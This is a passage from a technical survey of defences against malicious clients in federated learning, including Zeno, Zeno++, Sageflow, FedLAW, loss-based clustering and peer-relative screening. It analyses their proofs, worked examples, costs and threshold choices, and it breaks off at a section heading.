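The other August 2025 method, loss-based clustering, splits the clients into two groups by loss and averages the models in the low-loss group. Kritharakis and colleagues form the two groups with 2-means clustering, which starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, assigns each client to the nearer centre, and then moves each centre to the average loss of its group.

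The clustering experiments used 10 clients, 5 of them malicious, and identically distributed data, with attacks starting at round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10, clustering reached 67.0% accuracy without an attack and between 64.9% and 65.5% under label flipping, sign flipping and added noise. Multi-Krum scored 65.1% to 65.5% under the same attacks, so clustering had no advantage there. Under label flipping on MNIST, clustering scored 98.4% and Multi-Krum 49.8%. Multi-Krum's failure is unsurprising, because Krum's guarantee does not cover 5 malicious clients out of 10.

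Clustering splits the clients into two groups even when all of them are honest, so without an attack it still discards some honest clients in every round, unless all the losses are equal. In this test, that lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with plain averaging on any of the three datasets, about the size of the variation between runs. The drop could be much larger with skewed data, which the experiments did not cover, because the high-loss group would then be the clients with unusual data.

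The grouping also depends on the worst client's loss. Suppose three honest models have losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, and two malicious ones have losses of 1.5 and 100. The centres start at 0.50 and 100, so the model with a loss of 1.5 joins the honest group and the server averages it in. One attacker's extremely bad update can therefore get another's moderately harmful update accepted. The experiments could not reveal this, because all malicious clients used the same attack and acted independently. FedGreed would test the average with the 1.5-loss model included and reject that model if the loss rose.

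The server can run clustering without knowing the number of malicious clients, but according to the FedGreed paper, the guarantee requires a minimum number of honest ones. The proof sketch for clustering covers only the case where the server keeps the single model with the lowest loss. If the server's loss is within δ of the true loss everywhere, that model's true loss is at most the average true loss of the honest models plus 2δ. Keeping one model is therefore safe even if only one client is honest, but it loses the benefit of averaging. The experiments kept larger groups, which the sketch does not cover.

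### Weights instead of a cut

A server can also avoid choosing b by giving every update a weight. *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) weights each client's model by the client's number of training examples divided by the δ-th power of the model's loss. The server measures the loss on public data equal to 1% or 2% of the whole dataset, about as much as one client has. With δ = 0, this is ordinary federated averaging.

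A larger δ brings the weighting closer to dropping high-loss models entirely. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.5, five malicious ones have a loss of 2.5, and all clients have equally many examples. With δ = 1, each honest model gets five times the weight of a malicious one, and the malicious clients together get a sixth of the total weight. With δ = 5, the ratio is 3,125 and their share is about 0.03%. But a larger δ also lowers the weight of honest clients with unusual data. A model with a loss of 1.0 would get half the weight of one with a loss of 0.5 when δ = 1, and only a thirty-second when δ = 5. The operator has to guess how far apart honest and malicious losses will be, instead of how many clients are malicious.

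Park and colleagues found that loss alone could not identify every attack. When malicious clients on FMNIST reversed the sign of their updates and shrank them to a tenth of their size, the malicious and honest models had overlapping losses. But the malicious models' predictions were close to random, while the honest models were confident, at least about the classes in their own data. Sageflow therefore first removes models with high entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes. Entropy failed to detect models trained on mislabelled data, which were as confident as the honest ones. Loss separated those models clearly. Using only one of the two tests made the results significantly worse. The entropy test might also catch the near-random models that can rank first in FedGreed on highly skewed data.

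*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedLAW, which looks for the model and client weights that together give the lowest weighted sum of the clients' losses. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s may be non-zero. Without the cap, the best choice for a given model would be to put all the weight on the client with the lowest loss. If t = 1/(m − b) and s = m − b, the server has to give equal weight to m − b clients and drop the rest, much as Zeno does. A larger t lets the weights differ among the remaining clients.

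In each round, the server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients, who return their losses and gradients on it. The server then raises the weights of clients whose updates align with the new gradients, lowers the weights of clients that report high losses, and keeps the s largest weights. This takes two exchanges with the clients per round instead of one. Parsa and colleagues argue that the weights also correct the class imbalance that removing clients can cause among those that remain.

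The FedLAW experiments used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed data and 40% of clients flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative, Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then trims extreme values. With highly skewed data and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, its lead was smaller, 59.4% to 56.2%. Against an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates, FedLAW only matched the strongest alternatives.

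FedLAW still requires an estimate of q. Setting s = m − b requires a value for b, and when b is unknown, Parsa and colleagues start with s = m and reduce it. FedLAW also gives up the main advantage of clean data, because the clients report their own losses and a malicious client can report a loss of zero. The guarantee holds only when 2b + 2 ≤ m, so it does not cover a malicious majority. The experiments compared FedLAW only with defences that use no clean data, so they do not show whether learned weights would work better than dropping updates based on the server's own loss measurements.

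## How much data does a reliable score need?

Zeno's convergence theorem does not include n_r, the number of validation samples the server uses to score updates. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that a single sample is enough in theory. They also rely on this to argue that Zeno takes little computation, because with n_r = 1 the server's work grows in proportion to the number of clients, as it does for the mean and the median, while Krum's work grows with the square of that number.

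The test of this claim used 20 clients, 8 of which flipped labels. Larger scoring batches improved convergence a little, and a single sample (n_r = 1) still worked. But undefended averaging also trains well in that setting. If the server had ignored the scores and discarded updates at random, the updates it kept would still have been 40% malicious on average, so it would have followed the same direction as the plain mean, with more noise. The test therefore can't show that one sample ranks updates reliably.

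### The gap in the proof

The proof is sound for f_r, the loss on the scoring batch. To reach the true loss F, it holds the ranked updates fixed and averages over all the batches the server could have drawn, which turns f_r into F. This step is invalid because the server used the scoring batch to rank the updates, so the ranking depends on the batch.

In a small example, a model has two parameters and the loss on each sample is linear, so each sample's gradient is constant. The gradient is (1, 1) for 60% of samples and (1, −1) for the other 40%, which makes the true gradient (1, 0.2). There are two clients, one of them malicious, and the server discards one update, so m = 2 and b = q = 1. The honest client sends the true gradient, and applying it lowers the true loss by 1.04γ. The malicious client sends (−10, 12), and applying that raises the true loss by 7.6γ.

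Suppose the server draws one sample and the size penalty is negligible. On a (1, 1) sample, the malicious update seems to lower the loss by 2γ and the honest one by only 1.2γ, so the server keeps the malicious update. On a (1, −1) sample, the malicious update raises the loss by 22γ and the server rejects it. The server makes the wrong choice in 60% of rounds. With up to 29 samples, it makes the wrong choice only if every sample is (1, 1).

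| Scoring samples (n_r) | Chance of keeping the malicious update | Average change in the true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +4.14γ |
| 4 | 13% | +0.08γ |
| 8 | 1.7% | −0.89γ |

Under the theorem, the loss should fall by at least 0.52γ on average for every n_r, apart from a γ² term that becomes negligible as the learning rate shrinks. The sampling-noise term is zero because the honest update has no noise. But with one or four samples, the loss rises. Xie and colleagues assume that the loss has a minimum, which a linear loss does not, but the one-round theorem does not use that assumption.

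The example also shows the error in the proof's averaging. If the server keeps the malicious update after drawing one sample, that sample must have been (1, 1), and the update does lower the loss on it. The proof averages the update's effect over both kinds of sample, although the server would not have kept the update after drawing the other kind.

### Does the size penalty close the gap?

With the published settings, ρ = 0.0005 and γ = 0.1, the penalty stops this particular update. The update's squared length is 244, so its penalty is 0.122, and its score on a (1, 1) sample falls to 0.078, below the honest update's 0.119.

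The server can still accept a longer update. If the malicious client sends (−30, 60), the server measures a loss reduction of 3 on a (1, 1) sample, and subtracting the penalty of 2.25 leaves a score of 0.75. Applying this update raises the true loss by 18γ. With n_r = 4, the batch size Xie and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the server keeps the update in 13% of rounds and the true loss rises by 1.43γ on average. With eight samples, the true loss falls by 0.72γ on average. These settings satisfy the theorem's condition on ρ, because a linear loss has no downward curvature, so any positive penalty is large enough.

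Raising ρ limits the harm from an update that beats the honest one on a (1, 1) sample. Such an update can raise the true loss by up to about 23γ at ρ = 0.0005, but by only about 1.6γ at ρ = 0.005. However, a large penalty also favours short, useless updates, as in the example with five updates.

The example is artificial, since it has only two parameters and samples that disagree sharply about one of them. It disproves the claim that n_r does not matter, but it can't show how many samples a real network needs.

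The error seems to have received little attention apart from the objection by Molodtsov and colleagues. The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* repeats the claim that Zeno converges as fast as ordinary training and lists Zeno's need for validation data as its only weakness.

### A theorem that depends on the sample size

The proof can be repaired if it allows for scoring error. The server draws its batch last, so the updates do not depend on it, although the ranking does. If every score on the batch is within δ of its true value, an update that ranks above another can be at most 2δ worse in true score. The comparison with honest updates of the same rank therefore holds for the true loss F with an extra 2δ, and the rest of the proof can use F. This adds 2δ per round to the final bound. Since δ shrinks roughly as 1/√n_r, the guarantee now depends on the size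 of the scoring batch.

Kritharakis and colleagues use a δ with a similar role in their argument for loss-based clustering, but theirs has to hold for every possible model, which Zeno doesn't require. Their server reuses one dataset throughout training, so later models depend on that data. Drawing fresh data each round avoids this dependence. The assumption is also strong, and no finite δ satisfies it in the linear example, because the gap between the batch loss and the true loss grows without limit as the parameters grow.

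One analysis gives an error δ proportional to 1/M_S, where M_S is the number of server samples, but does not spell out the conditions for this rate. The error of an average of independent samples usually shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√M_S. With a hundred times more data, the error would be a hundred times smaller at the faster rate and ten times smaller at the usual one.

*LiD-FL* (2024) uses the slower rate. If the loss on any sample lies between 0 and H, the paper's condition for estimating a model's loss to within η with probability p is at least 2H² ln(2/(1 − p))/η² samples. With H = 5, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95, that is about 18,400 samples. This figure has to cover every loss with that range, including the hardest to estimate. It is also for estimating one model's loss, while a server that ranks updates needs only the difference between two losses, which is often much easier to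 estimate.

The bound that Xie and colleagues prove for Zeno++ accounts for scoring noise through a limit on how far the server's gradient may be from the true one. A larger n_s reduces the part of that distance due to sampling, but not the part due to differences between the validation and training data.

### How often does a noisy score put a bad update first?

Take a good update and a bad one. For each validation sample, compute how much higher the loss is after a trial step with the bad update than after one with the good update. Let Δ be the mean of this gap and s its standard deviation across samples. If the server scores both updates on the same n samples, the chance that it ranks the bad one first is about

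Φ(−Δ√n / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To halve the gap that the server can detect, it needs four times as many samples.

The table uses Δ = 0.1 and s = 0.4. Its last two columns apply these error rates to a server that keeps one of two updates, an honest one equal to the true gradient or a malicious one that reverses it. They give the average step as a share of the honest step, first when the reversed gradient has normal length and then when it is ten times as long. A negative number means the model moves in the wrong direction on average.

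| Samples | Wrong ranking | Average step, normal length | Average step, ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.20 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.38 | −2.4 |
| 16 | 16% | 0.68 | −0.75 |
| 64 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

If attackers send a reversed gradient of normal length, the server makes slow progress even with one sample, because it only has to choose correctly more than half of the time. This fits the finding that n_r = 1 still worked, since the label-flipping clients in that test did not enlarge their updates. If attackers enlarge the reversed gradient, a wrong choice does ten times as much damage, and the server needs at least 29 samples to make any progress.

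Both lengths have the same error rate because enlarging an update scales Δ and s equally, as long as the step is short enough for the loss to be nearly linear. The enlarged update in the earlier example with loss ½‖x‖² was easier to detect only because that loss curves upwards, so lengthening a step in the wrong direction raises the loss more than proportionally.

The formula also predicts that scoring becomes harder as training goes on. For a reversed gradient, Δ/s equals the length of the true gradient divided by the standard deviation, across samples, of the gradient's component in that direction. The true gradient shrinks near a minimum, but the standard deviation may not. If the true gradient halves in length and the standard deviation stays the same, the server needs four times as many samples for the same error rate. With a fixed n_r, Zeno therefore has a milder version of the weakness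 that Xie and colleagues found in Krum's guarantee. It is milder because only the noise in one direction affects Zeno's comparison, whereas Krum's distances include the noise in every parameter.

Given the estimate, Allen-Zhu and colleagues' explanation for why Zeno fails under sign flipping is plausible, but checking it requires Δ and s for their network.

The normal approximation is poor for very small batches, especially if an attacker chooses the update. In the linear example, (−10, 12) scores better than the honest update by 0.8γ on 60% of samples and worse by 22.8γ on the other 40%. With one sample, the approximation gives a 23% chance of a wrong ranking, but the true chance is 60%. With four samples, the approximation gives 7% and the true chance is 13%. With eight, both are 1.7%. A malicious client can therefore exploit a tiny scoring batch by sending an update that does slightly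 better on most samples and far worse on the rest.

### Why both losses must use the same samples

Some validation images are hard for every version of the model. If the server tested one update on easy images and another on hard ones, the second would look worse even if it were just as good. When the server tests both updates on the same images, the effect of difficulty on the comparison mostly cancels out.

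Suppose the loss per image has a standard deviation of 1 after either update, and the two losses on the same image have a correlation of 0.92. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4, the value of s in the table. If the server scored the two updates on separate images, the standard deviation would be √2, or about 1.41. With 64 images for each update and Δ = 0.1, the chance of a wrong ranking would rise from 2.3% to about 29%, and the server would need 800 images per update to get back to 2.3%.

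Using the same images matters even more at small learning rates. A step one tenth as long changes the loss about one tenth as much, so Δ is ten times smaller. On the same images, s also shrinks about tenfold, and the error rate hardly changes. On separate images, the noise comes mainly from differences between the images and does not shrink, so the server would need about a hundred times as many images to keep the same error rate.

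LFR benefits in the same way. Removing one client in a hundred changes the combined model very little, but if the server averages updates and tests every combination on the same examples, the noise shrinks along with the effect. For short steps, LFR then needs about as many samples as testing each update alone. This does not help ERR, which changes only when predicted labels change.

When the server only ranks updates, the loss before the trial step, f_r(x), doesn't affect the order because it is the same for every client. Xie and colleagues could have skipped it and saved 4 of their 84 loss evaluations. A server that compares each score with a fixed threshold, as in Zeno+, must compute this loss on the same batch as the loss after the step.

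### What scoring costs

The basic unit of work is a forward pass, in which the server runs one example through one version of the model. Computing a gradient on one example takes roughly three times as long. The table compares the methods in their designers' settings and in some larger ones.

| Method | Clients | Validation samples | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 20 | 4 | 84 forward passes per round |
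| Krum | 20 | none | 190 distances per round |
| Zeno | 100 | 4 | 404 forward passes per round |
| Zeno | 100 | 64 | 6,464 forward passes per round |
| Krum | 100 | none | 4,950 distances per round |
| LFR or ERR | 100 | 100 | 10,100 forward passes per round, plus 102 runs of the combining rule |
| Loss-based clustering | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 forward passes per round |
| Zeno++ | 10 | 128 per refresh | 12.8 gradients per step |

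LFR needs a lot of compute mostly because it uses 100 examples. Zeno with 100 clients and n_r = 100 would also take 10,100 forward passes. Beyond those passes, LFR has to combine the updates repeatedly, which takes little compute for an average but can take considerable compute for a median over millions of parameters.

Zeno++ needs much less computation because the server reuses one gradient for many updates. Its 12.8 gradients take about as much computation as 38 forward passes. For each arriving update, the server then computes only the update's length and one inner product. But all the updates that arrive before the next refresh share the same sampling error, so an unlucky batch can bias ten steps in a row.

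Zeno's advantage over Krum with 20 clients depends on the assumption that a forward pass takes about as much computation as a distance between two updates. That is accurate for a fully connected network, which uses each weight once per example. A convolutional network, the kind used in the Zeno experiments, applies the same small filters at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes more operations than there are parameters.

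*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) uses a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 545,000 weights. A forward pass takes about 6.1 million multiplications, as much computation as 11 distances. On this network, Zeno with 20 clients and four samples would need about five times as much computation as Krum. It would need less than half as much as Krum if a pass took the same computation as one distance. Krum's computation grows faster with the number of clients, so Zeno would need less than Krum from about 92 clients.

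Whether the server can use a larger scoring batch without delaying training depends on how much computation each client does per round. A client that computes a gradient on 100 examples does the equivalent of about 300 forward passes. Zeno with 20 clients and 64 samples needs 1,344 forward passes, more than four times as much, so the clients would have to wait unless the server had faster hardware or scored updates in parallel. If each client takes many local steps, the same scoring work adds little to the round.

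A server can also save work by testing updates on fewer, better-chosen samples. *DPVS-Shapley* (2024), which measures how much each client contributes to a model, uses earlier results to divide the validation data into easy and difficult examples. It then samples low-confidence examples more often and assumes that the model would still label the skipped ones correctly. This avoids computation on examples that would rarely distinguish one client from another. Using the method as a defence would be risky, because an update that ruins accuracy on an easy class could pass until the server next sampled that class.

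### Can a small, balanced dataset replace a large one?

*VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) tests how the size and class mix of the validation data affect scoring. Its method chooses which clients take part in each round and has no defence against attacks. The server scores each client's model by how much it lowers the validation loss, giving zero if the loss rises, and divides each score by the best in the round. It then favours clients with a high average over their last five scores, with a bonus for having taken part often.

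They trained a model to recognise 14 kinds of attack and normal traffic in a dataset of network traffic from connected devices. There were 100 clients with very different data, and ten took part in each of 100 rounds. One version of the server held 110,407 validation samples in the same class proportions as the full dataset. The other held 2,250, with 150 from each of the 15 classes. The table gives averages over three runs in per cent, along with the result of choosing clients at random:

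| Measure | 110,407 proportional samples | 2,250 balanced samples | Random choice of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.9 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Macro F1 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 55.7 |
| Precision | 80.3 | 73.9 | 72.8 |

Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and counts rare classes as much as common ones. With the small dataset, scoring kept nearly all its benefit on accuracy and macro F1. Lakas and Ferrag write that all measures changed by less than one percentage point, but precision fell by more than six points, and scoring lost most of its precision advantage over random choice. Precision varied by four to five points between runs, so some of that drop may be chance.

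The smaller dataset lost less information than its size suggests. It had 150 samples per class, the most the rarest class allowed, so both datasets had about the same amount of data on that class. The larger one mostly added samples of common classes, which the server could already judge well.

Lakas and Ferrag attribute the similar results to the score being a difference between two losses on the same data, which they say largely cancels any bias in the class mix. The subtraction does largely cancel differences in difficulty between samples, but not the effect of the class mix. Suppose an update lowers the loss on the rarest class by 0.5 and raises it on the other 14 classes by 0.01. On the balanced data, where the rarest class has a fifteenth of the weight, the average loss falls by 0.024. On the proportional data, where it has about 0.14% of the weight, the average loss rises by 0.009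 and the client scores zero. The experiment suggests that such cases were uncommon or had little effect on training, which may not hold for other tasks.

The comparison changed both the size and the class mix, so it can't separate their effects. Both datasets also came from the same source as the clients' data, and all the clients were honest. A wrong score in VARS-FL only lets a less useful client take part, while in Zeno it can let a harmful update into the model.

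The larger dataset also required more computation. Scoring ten models on 110,407 samples takes 1.1 million forward passes per round. Clients held 3,250 samples on average and went through them three times, so ten average clients would compute 97,500 gradients, equivalent to about 290,000 forward passes. The server's scoring therefore took nearly four times as much computation as the training, although Lakas and Ferrag call it modest by comparison. With 2,250 samples, scoring takes 22,500 passes, or about 8% of the training computation.

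Averaging scores over several rounds also reduces noise. If the errors are independent, averaging five scores has the same effect as using a batch five times larger. With Δ = 0.1 and s = 0.4, five scores on 16 samples each would reduce the chance of a wrong ranking from 16% to about 1.3%. But the server has to draw new samples each time, because errors from one fixed validation dataset recur in every round. It also has to know which client sent which update. Even then, a malicious client can behave well for several rounds before it attacks.

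### When the samples come from somewhere else

Mai and colleagues tested scoring with small datasets that did not match the clients' data. For handwritten characters, the server had 900 synthetic images of letters and digits in a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from STL-10, a different collection that lacks frogs, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A model trained on the server's data alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task.

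They adapted the Zeno++ score to updates from several local training steps, without rescaling them. In each round the server sampled 20 clients, discarded the half with the lowest scores and combined the others with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates, with strengths between 0.1 and 10.1, and the other half trained on wrong labels. In some runs, the server also trained the combined model briefly on its own 900 images in every round. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for moderately skewed client data, with a low weight on the server's own training:

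| Malicious clients | Neither | Scoring only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.8 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 56.6 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| 60% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 53.6 |

Scoring alone made results worse with 30% malicious clients and did not help with 60%. Mai and colleagues attribute the drop at 30% to the filter removing honest updates that the geometric median, which already tolerates a minority of malicious ones, could have used. The server's own training had almost no effect by itself. Combining it with scoring gave the best result under both attacks, but with 60% malicious clients accuracy was still 20 points below the attack-free level.

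The paper describes the server as an extra honest learner that pulls the model back when the clients' updates go wrong. The same pattern appeared with the handwritten characters. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy was 83.0% without scoring, 71.4% with scoring alone, and 84.7% with both scoring and server training. Every run used 900 images, so it is unclear whether more images from the same mismatched source would have made scoring work without server training.

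## Where should the acceptance threshold sit?

Zeno++ does not rank updates, so the operator has to set the passing score in advance through ρ and ε.

### The threshold as an angle

In Zeno++, an update passes if its cosine with the server's stored gradient v is at least ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖². This cut-off changes during training because the length of v changes, even though ρ, γ and ε stay fixed. The table shows the cut-off for the two groups of settings that Xie and colleagues used.

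| ‖v‖² | Image settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) | Language settings (γ = 20, ρ = 10, ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.08 | everything passes |
| 0.098 or less | everything passes | everything passes |

With the image settings, the server accepts even an exact reversal of v once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098. Each such step does little damage because its size is limited by the length of v, which is then at most 0.31, so the parameters move by at most 0.031. The estimated rise in loss from any accepted update never exceeds γε, which is 0.01 here. If the loss is ½‖x‖² and v is the exact gradient, malicious clients that send reversed gradients can push the model out to ‖x‖² = 0.098, where the loss is 0.049, before the server starts rejecting their updates. This attack can keep the model from settling at the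 minimum but cannot drive it far away.

The language settings are much more lenient. Xie and colleagues advise that a large γ requires a large ρ and ε. The cosine form supports this for ρ, since the cut-off depends on ρ/γ, but the threshold −γε already scales with γ without a larger ε. Between the two experiments they raised γ 200-fold, ρ 5,000-fold and ε 20-fold. If ‖v‖² was around 2 in the language runs, the server accepted any flipped update whose honest original had a cosine of 0.5 or less. The low false-rejection rate of 10.1% may therefore reflect a lenient cut-off.

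### Does a cut-off near zero explain the false rejections?

On the image task, Zeno++ rejected between 47% and 61% of honest updates. A vector unrelated to v has a 50% chance of passing a cut-off of zero, so a rejection rate near 50% could mean that honest updates carried almost no information about v. It could also mean that they pointed slightly towards v, but by less than ρ required.

The next table compares these two explanations. In both cases the honest cosines follow a bell curve centred on 0.02, the highest cut-off possible with the image settings. The standard deviation is 0.01 in the narrow case and 0.05 in the wide one. Flipping an update reverses the sign of its cosine.

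| Cut-off | Narrow: honest accepted | Narrow: flipped accepted | Wide: honest accepted | Wide: flipped accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.1% | 58% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0% | 27% | 8% |

Both cases give 50% false rejections at a cut-off of 0.02, but they call for different remedies. In the narrow case the cut-off causes the rejections, and lowering it to zero would recover nearly all the honest updates with almost no risk of accepting flipped ones. In the wide case the rejections come from noise, so a cut-off low enough to recover more honest updates would also accept more flipped ones.

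The evidence is mixed. With 8 of 10 clients malicious, about 63% of the accepted updates would be flipped ones in the wide case, which would probably move the model the wrong way. Zeno++ still made reasonable progress, and Xie and colleagues say that it filtered out most harmful updates, both of which fit the narrow case better. But the false-rejection rate stayed fairly close to 50% across six combinations of delay and attackers, which is natural in the wide case and would be something of a coincidence in the narrow one. A histogram of the honest and malicious cosines would settle the question, and an operator can easily make one in a trial run without real attackers.

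Noise in v matters in either case. If two independent gradient estimates have a typical cosine of 0.02, each has a cosine of about √0.02, or 0.14, with the true gradient. Honest updates would score well above the cut-off if they were compared with the true gradient. A larger scoring batch would therefore reduce false rejections even at the same threshold.

### What the theorems guarantee

Xie and colleagues prove two error bounds for Zeno++, under these assumptions:

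- The true loss F and the loss on a scoring batch are both L-smooth.
- The squared length of the true gradient never exceeds V₁, and ‖v‖² always lies between V₂ and V₁, with V₂ above zero.
- The expected squared distance between the gradient on a scoring batch and the true gradient is at most V₃. This covers both sampling noise and any mismatch between the validation and training data.
- The stored gradient v is at most k steps old, and γ is less than 1 and less than 1/L.
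- The size penalty satisfies ρ ≥ α√γ·V₁/V₂, where α is a positive constant that links ρ to the speed of convergence.

For non-convex losses, after T accepted updates, the average of E‖∇F‖² is at most

(F(x₀) − F(x*)) / (α√γ·T) + (√γ/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

where x₀ is the starting point and x* minimises F. With γ = 1/(LT), this becomes O(1/(α√T)). The other theorem adds the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. The expected gap to the minimum then shrinks by a factor of 1 − α√γ with each accepted update, down to the same error term. The preprint describes these results as convergence to a critical point and to a global optimum. In the published version, Xie and colleagues claim only an error bound.

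An old v, validation data that differ from the training data, and a lenient ε all raise the error term. A larger ρ permits a larger α, which improves the bound. According to Xie and colleagues, a large ρ speeds up convergence but lets fewer updates pass, while a positive ε lets more pass, including more malicious ones.

### Does the rate survive?

T counts only accepted updates, so the rate means something only if updates can pass. No cosine exceeds 1, so an update can pass only if

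ρ ≤ γ(1 + ε/‖v‖²)

The theorem, however, requires ρ to be at least α√γ·V₁/V₂, and √γ is much larger than γ when γ is small. With L = 1, T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, γ is 0.0001 and ρ has to be at least 0.001, even in the best case where V₁ equals V₂. At that minimum ρ, the required cosine is 10 − ε/‖v‖². With ε = 0, the server would reject every update, including an exact copy of v, and training would never complete a step. With ε = 0.1, updates could pass only while ‖v‖² was below about 0.011.

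For any update to pass, the two conditions together force

α ≤ √γ · (V₂ + ε)/V₁

With γ = 1/(LT), the largest permissible α therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The product α√T then stops growing, so more training no longer reduces O(1/(α√T)). The rate holds only if α stays fixed as T grows, but then the server eventually accepts nothing unless v is very short.

The constant is also too large for the bound to be informative. The O(·) term hides an error term of V₁/2, which comes from bounding the inner product of the update with the gap between v and the true gradient. With the image settings, the bound on the average squared gradient is then at least 25V₁, although the assumptions already limit that average to V₁. For any settings that let updates pass, the bound is at least V₁/2, and it is at least V₁ whenever ‖v‖² can vary by a factor of two. The theorems therefore do not explain why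 Zeno++ worked in the experiments.

### A condition for a safe threshold

The test does support a simpler guarantee about one step. Let r be the relative error of the server's gradient, which is the distance between v and the true gradient divided by the length of v. The smoothness of F and the acceptance test together imply that every accepted update lowers the true loss if

ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖² > r + γL/2

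The left side is the cosine cut-off. It has to exceed the server's error plus an allowance for curvature, which the first-order score ignores. For example, with the loss ½‖x‖², L = 1 and γ = 0.1, an accepted update needs a cosine above 0.05 to lower the loss, even if v is exact, but the image settings never require more than 0.02. In that example, ρ would have to be above 0.005 instead of 0.002.

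The error term is a much harder problem. If V is about 50 times the squared length of the true gradient, as the typical cosine of 0.02 implies, then r is about 0.99. A cut-off that high would reject every honest update, because honest updates have a cosine of only about 0.14 even with the true gradient. Reducing r to 0.1 by sampling alone would take roughly 5,000 times as many images per scoring batch. That is more than 600,000 images, and the whole training set has 50,000.

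Therefore, no threshold can guarantee descent at these batch sizes and still leave the server enough updates to train on. Zeno++ instead relies on errors averaging out, which is reasonable for noise from honest clients but does not protect against updates designed to exploit the error in v.

Mismatched validation data also increase r. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) applies the same test to averages of groups of clients and still assumes that the two kinds of data are close.

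### What the sensitivity tests found

Xie and colleagues varied ρ, ε and k on CIFAR-10 under sign flipping, with delays of up to 15 steps, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach a loss of 0.2. With 4 malicious clients, they varied ρ and set ε to 0, 0.05 and 0.1. With 6, they varied ρ and k at ε = 0. Changing ε made little difference, while a larger ρ or k slowed convergence.

The theorem that a larger ρ makes convergence faster measures progress per accepted update. The experiment counts passes through the data, including the work on rejected updates, so its finding on ρ does not necessarily contradict the theorem. An operator who pays for all the computing should give more weight to the experiment.

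The results also suggest how long v was. Raising ρ from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the cut-off by 0.01. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0 raises it by the same amount when ‖v‖² is 10, and by less when v is longer. If ρ mattered and ε did not, ‖v‖² was probably well above 10 for most of training. The tests stopped at a loss of 0.2, so they provide little evidence about the late stage, when v may be short enough for ε to disable the filter.

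Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Stable K-Asynchronous Federated Learning with Unbounded Stale Gradients*, tested how much the server's data matter. They ran Zeno++ with 100 clients on handwritten digits for 1,500 steps and compared it with their own method for handling stale updates. The server held either all ten digits or only one, and recomputed v every k = 2 or 5 steps. With all ten digits and k = 2, Zeno++ learned faster than their method for the first 300 steps but ended with lower accuracy. Accuracy was worse with k = 5. With a single digit, accuracy dropped sharply and kept fluctuating around a low level.

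The single-digit failure occurs because the loss on pictures of only one digit falls fastest if the model labels everything as that digit, so v points towards that useless model and the server accepts the updates that agree. The result for k = 5 is harder to explain, since Xie and colleagues trained successfully with k = 10. Zhou and colleagues used ρ = 0.02 with γ = 0.1, so their cut-off approached 0.2 when v was long, ten times the highest cut-off in the original image settings. A stricter cut-off leaves less room for error in v, which may be why staleness hurt more.

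### When an honest client fails a threshold of zero

When clients' data differ, an honest update can fail a threshold of zero even without noise. A client with few sevens may send an update that makes the model worse at sevens, even though averaging it with updates from clients with many sevens would have improved the model.

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, call a fixed threshold of zero brittle for this reason and compare each update with the others in its round instead. Their server works in four steps:

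1. It applies each update to the current model by itself and records the change in accuracy on 1,000 validation images.
2. It finds the median change, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the changes from that median.
3. It computes z, the client's change minus the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The factor makes the denominator match the standard deviation for a bell curve.
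4. It accepts the update if z is at least −3.5 and the update also passes a separate check of its direction and length.

For an update of ordinary length, the separate check requires a cosine of at least 0.1 with the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates.

Suppose eight honest clients change the accuracy by +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9 percentage points, and two malicious clients change it by −6 and −8. A threshold of zero rejects both malicious updates and three honest ones. The peer-relative rule sets the cut-off at about −1.6 points, based on a median of −0.05 and a MAD of 0.3, so the server keeps all eight honest updates and rejects both malicious ones.

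The peer-relative rule depends on the median client being honest. If five of the ten were malicious, with changes from −6 to −10, and the honest changes ran from +0.4 to −0.9, the median would be −3.45 and the cut-off about −22 points, so every update would pass. A fixed threshold would still reject the five malicious updates. The peer-relative rule therefore again requires an honest majority, which validation data had made unnecessary. It is also hard to apply to Zeno++, where one client may have sent all the recent updates.

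### How the peer-relative rule performed

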